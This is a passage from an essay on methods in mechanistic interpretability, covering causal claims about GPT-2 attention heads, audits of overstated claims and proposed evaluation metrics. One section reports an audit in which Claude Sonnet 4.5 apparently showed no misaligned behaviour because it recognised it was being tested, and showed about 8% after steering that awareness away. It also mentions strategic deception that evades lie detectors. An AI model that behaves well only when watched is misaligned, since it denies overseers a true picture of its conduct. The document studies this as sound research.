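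Several things remain uncertain after the rerun, including the effect of chance if the model samples its words. Suppose the model refuses whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below its probability of refusing, and the intervention raises that probability from 0.4 to 0.6. The intervention would change a run that drew 0.5 from compliance to refusal, but would not affect the outcome of a run that drew 0.7. The researcher has to either reuse the original draw or limit the claim to probabilities.

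The phrase "what would have happened" also leaves open whether later heads may respond to the change. Both the total effect, which includes their responses, and the direct effect, which excludes them, are therefore correct answers.

The hardest thing to determine is what the change means, because the Colosseum activation may differ from the Eiffel Tower activation in period, shape and building material as well as in city. An answer of "Rome" would show what this replacement does on this prompt but, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, it would not establish that layer 5 encodes location. Their pessimism is right for counterfactuals about concepts, such as "if the model had recognised the danger", but too strong for counterfactuals about a specified vector.

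### One claim in ten versions

The claim that head 9.9 in GPT-2 small copies the name "Mary" has at least ten versions, and each needs its own experiment.

| Version | Method and scope | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| On the Mary and John prompt, the head attends to "Mary". | Observational, single example | Record its attention weights at the final "to". |
| Its output there favours "Mary". | Observational, single example | Multiply the output by the final matrix and compare "Mary" with "John" and with unrelated names. |
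| Without that output, "Mary" would have had a lower logit. | Causal, single example | Rerun the prompt with the output replaced, once with later parts free to respond and once with them frozen. |
| The head copies the right name and doesn't merely suppress the wrong one. | Causal, single example | Patch in its output from a prompt whose answer is "Alice", and check that the logit of "Alice" rises. |
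| It does so on average over the template. | Causal, class | Repeat the patch on a random sample with both orders of the names, and report the spread. |
| It does so on every prompt of the template. | Causal, class | Run every prompt, or prove a bound. |
| The model needs the head for this task. | Causal, class | Remove it with the backup heads intact, then again with them disabled. |
| One latent in its output stands for "Mary". | Decompositional, class | Train dictionaries with several seeds, look for the latent in each, and remove it. |
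| The head copies any name it attends to, in any text. | Causal, universal for one model | Patch names on varied text, search for exceptions, and look for a proof from the weights. |
| Every model of this kind has such a head. | Causal, universal across models | Find candidates in other seeds, sizes and designs, and repeat the patches. |

Wang and colleagues' measurements largely support the claim about the average prompt. The claims about every prompt and about any text are harder to support, because a random sample can miss rare exceptions.

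Even if the head copies "Mary", the claim that the model needs the head looks false in its ordinary sense, because the backup heads largely make up for the loss of the name movers.

### Two audits of published claims

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often papers word their claims more strongly than their methods allow. They took 186 claims from 50 papers and assigned one rung to each claim's method and another to its wording. Patching counts as intervention, for example, while phrases such as "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" count as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%) had wording on a higher rung than the method, with a 95% interval of 44% to 63% from resampling whole papers.

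Most of the overstated claims were one rung too high, typically because they described a patching result as "the circuit". Another 12.4% of claims were two rungs too high, typically because they used "encodes" for a probing result. About 53% of claims were overstated both in abstracts and elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the problem. The rate was higher in papers on circuit discovery (an average of 64% per paper) than in applied work (35%).

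Claude Opus 4.5 made the main annotations under human oversight, and seven language models then classified the same claims again. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.66 for the method's rung and 0.56 for the wording's rung. The wording score fell below the 0.6 threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. When Claude Opus 4.5 repeated the task with one fixed prompt, the share fell to 41.9%, which is below the interval's lower bound, so the interval understates the uncertainty.

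The coding rules also raise the figure. They treat "may encode" the same as "encodes", and they count "the circuit" as a claim that no other circuit exists, even where the authors mean only the one they found. The share falls to 47% if gaps that rest solely on such conventions are treated as harmless. The rules conflict with the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer other researchers, which treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. By the checklist, a probing paper that uses "encodes" has no gap. The sample was also not random. The audit is fair evidence that the field's vocabulary is loose, but Joshi and colleagues warn against reading it as evidence that the findings are wrong.

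Lin and Liu checked whether papers state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence would single out the causal claim. Activation patching requires, among other things, that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, that the patch does not activate a dormant one, and that the chosen measure captures the behaviour. None of the ten papers in their first audit had a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a validation score, such as faithfulness, as if it established the causal claim, and three more did so partly.

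Lin and Liu picked these ten papers by hand, and one person coded them. Some codes are debatable, since a paper can test an assumption without having a section named after it. For example, Wang and colleagues' paper is coded as having no falsifiability test, although they searched for subsets of heads that would break their completeness criterion and reported the failures they found.

A second audit, in which two coders assessed 30 papers, again found no dedicated section on assumptions. That result was almost certain in advance, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and an abstract can hardly contain such a section. Between 19 and 26 of the papers, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements, gave a validation score instead of an argument about identification. The coders agreed only weakly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions,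 with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26.

### Three proposed remedies

Lin and Liu want a disclosure rule modelled on econometrics, where authors who claim a causal effect are expected to state what the claim depends on. Under the rule, authors would say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. They would then number their assumptions, give for each a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it, and explain what follows if the assumptions fail. The rule takes little effort to follow and leaves the choice of method open. But authors may paste in the same paragraph every time, a weakness Lin and Liu acknowledge.

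Hu, Jiang and colleagues (November 2026) propose a way to choose the next experiment. They start from the premise that every result depends on how researchers measured it. They then ask whether the chosen unit suits the phenomenon, whether the model uses the information in it, what operation it performs, how the operations depend on each other, and what stays the same across seeds or models. After answering the last question, researchers may go back and choose another unit.

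The scheme's example of dependence between parts comes from mice preparing a movement, when the relevant area of cortex is active in both hemispheres. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both, it did not recover in time for the movement. Evidently, each side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing one side alone could not have shown this. Testing name movers and their backups requires the same pair of experiments. But the scheme has no scores or thresholds, so two teams could follow it and still disagree about whether a step has succeeded.

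Barez and colleagues (November 2026) supply scores. They evaluate a result on five dimensions: whether importance scores match measured effects, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, whether it survives new seeds and paraphrases, whether the parts are causally responsible, and whether people can use the explanation to predict or repair the model. For causal responsibility, let $M$ be the model's average performance, $M_{-S}$ its performance with the parts $S$ replaced, and $M_S$ its performance with everything else replaced. Then

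$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{-S}}{M}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_S}{M}.$$

Part A of the OR network scores 0 for necessity and 1 for sufficiency, while part A of the AND network scores 1 for necessity and 0 for sufficiency. Reporting both scores is better than reporting only one. Specificity is defined as the effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. This score depends on the list of controls. For example, a head that affects every behaviour equally scores 0.5 with one control and 0.1 with nine.

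High scores can still mislead. On prompts that repeat "Mary" three times, the original Mary and John circuit has a sufficiency of about 2.6, because the ablation erased information that hampers the full model. Readers can't identify this cause from the score alone, but they would have known where to look if the paper had stated the assumption that the ablation removes nothing relevant. Barez and colleagues concede that other metrics could be reasonable, that thresholds may be arbitrary, and that evaluating all five dimensions takes a lot of resources. Any causal paper should at least disclose its assumptions, and reporting the full set of scores makes most sense when someone will rely on the result.

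Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), go further and include the standard in their definition of the field, which requires explanations to be causal and falsifiable. This definition would exclude much of the observational work that supplies candidates for later tests.

### Is usefulness enough?

Some researchers doubt that the field should judge its work by explanations. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda's team proposes measuring progress by proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that track a larger goal. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, but could not tell how much a lower error mattered. It learned more from testing the latents on tasks, where simpler methods often did better. In *Interpretability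 Can Be Actionable* (2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues similarly want to judge interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible.

The team's main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In existing tests the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, and the rate rose to about 8%. They only partly understood the model, and they derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

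Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy but fail on the real goal. In the audit, the steering vector may have removed the model's awareness of the test, or it may have disturbed the model in a way that produces bad behaviour by itself. Either would raise the rate to 8%, but only in the first case would the auditors learn how the model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it. Google DeepMind calls this problem a core difficulty of such work. The usefulness of the result therefore depends on a causal claim about the vector, and testing that claim requires controls such as random vectors of the same size.

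Gao (2025) argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, like software repaired by flipping settings until it ran. Knowing why a method works helps predict where it will fail, which matters because future models will differ from current ones. But Gao also admits that the strictest available measures of understanding score every existing technique at zero, so they can't yet be used to rank techniques.

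The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Google DeepMind accepts a falsifiable prediction about a model's behaviour as a proxy task, but warns that optimising too hard for any proxy will lead to overfitting. For instance, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would pass a benchmark full of them and miss strategic deception. A tool's usefulness is enough to support the claim that it works on inputs like those tested, but it is weak evidence for a claim about mechanism. In fact-editing experiments, edits succeeded at layers where tracing had found no sign of the fact.
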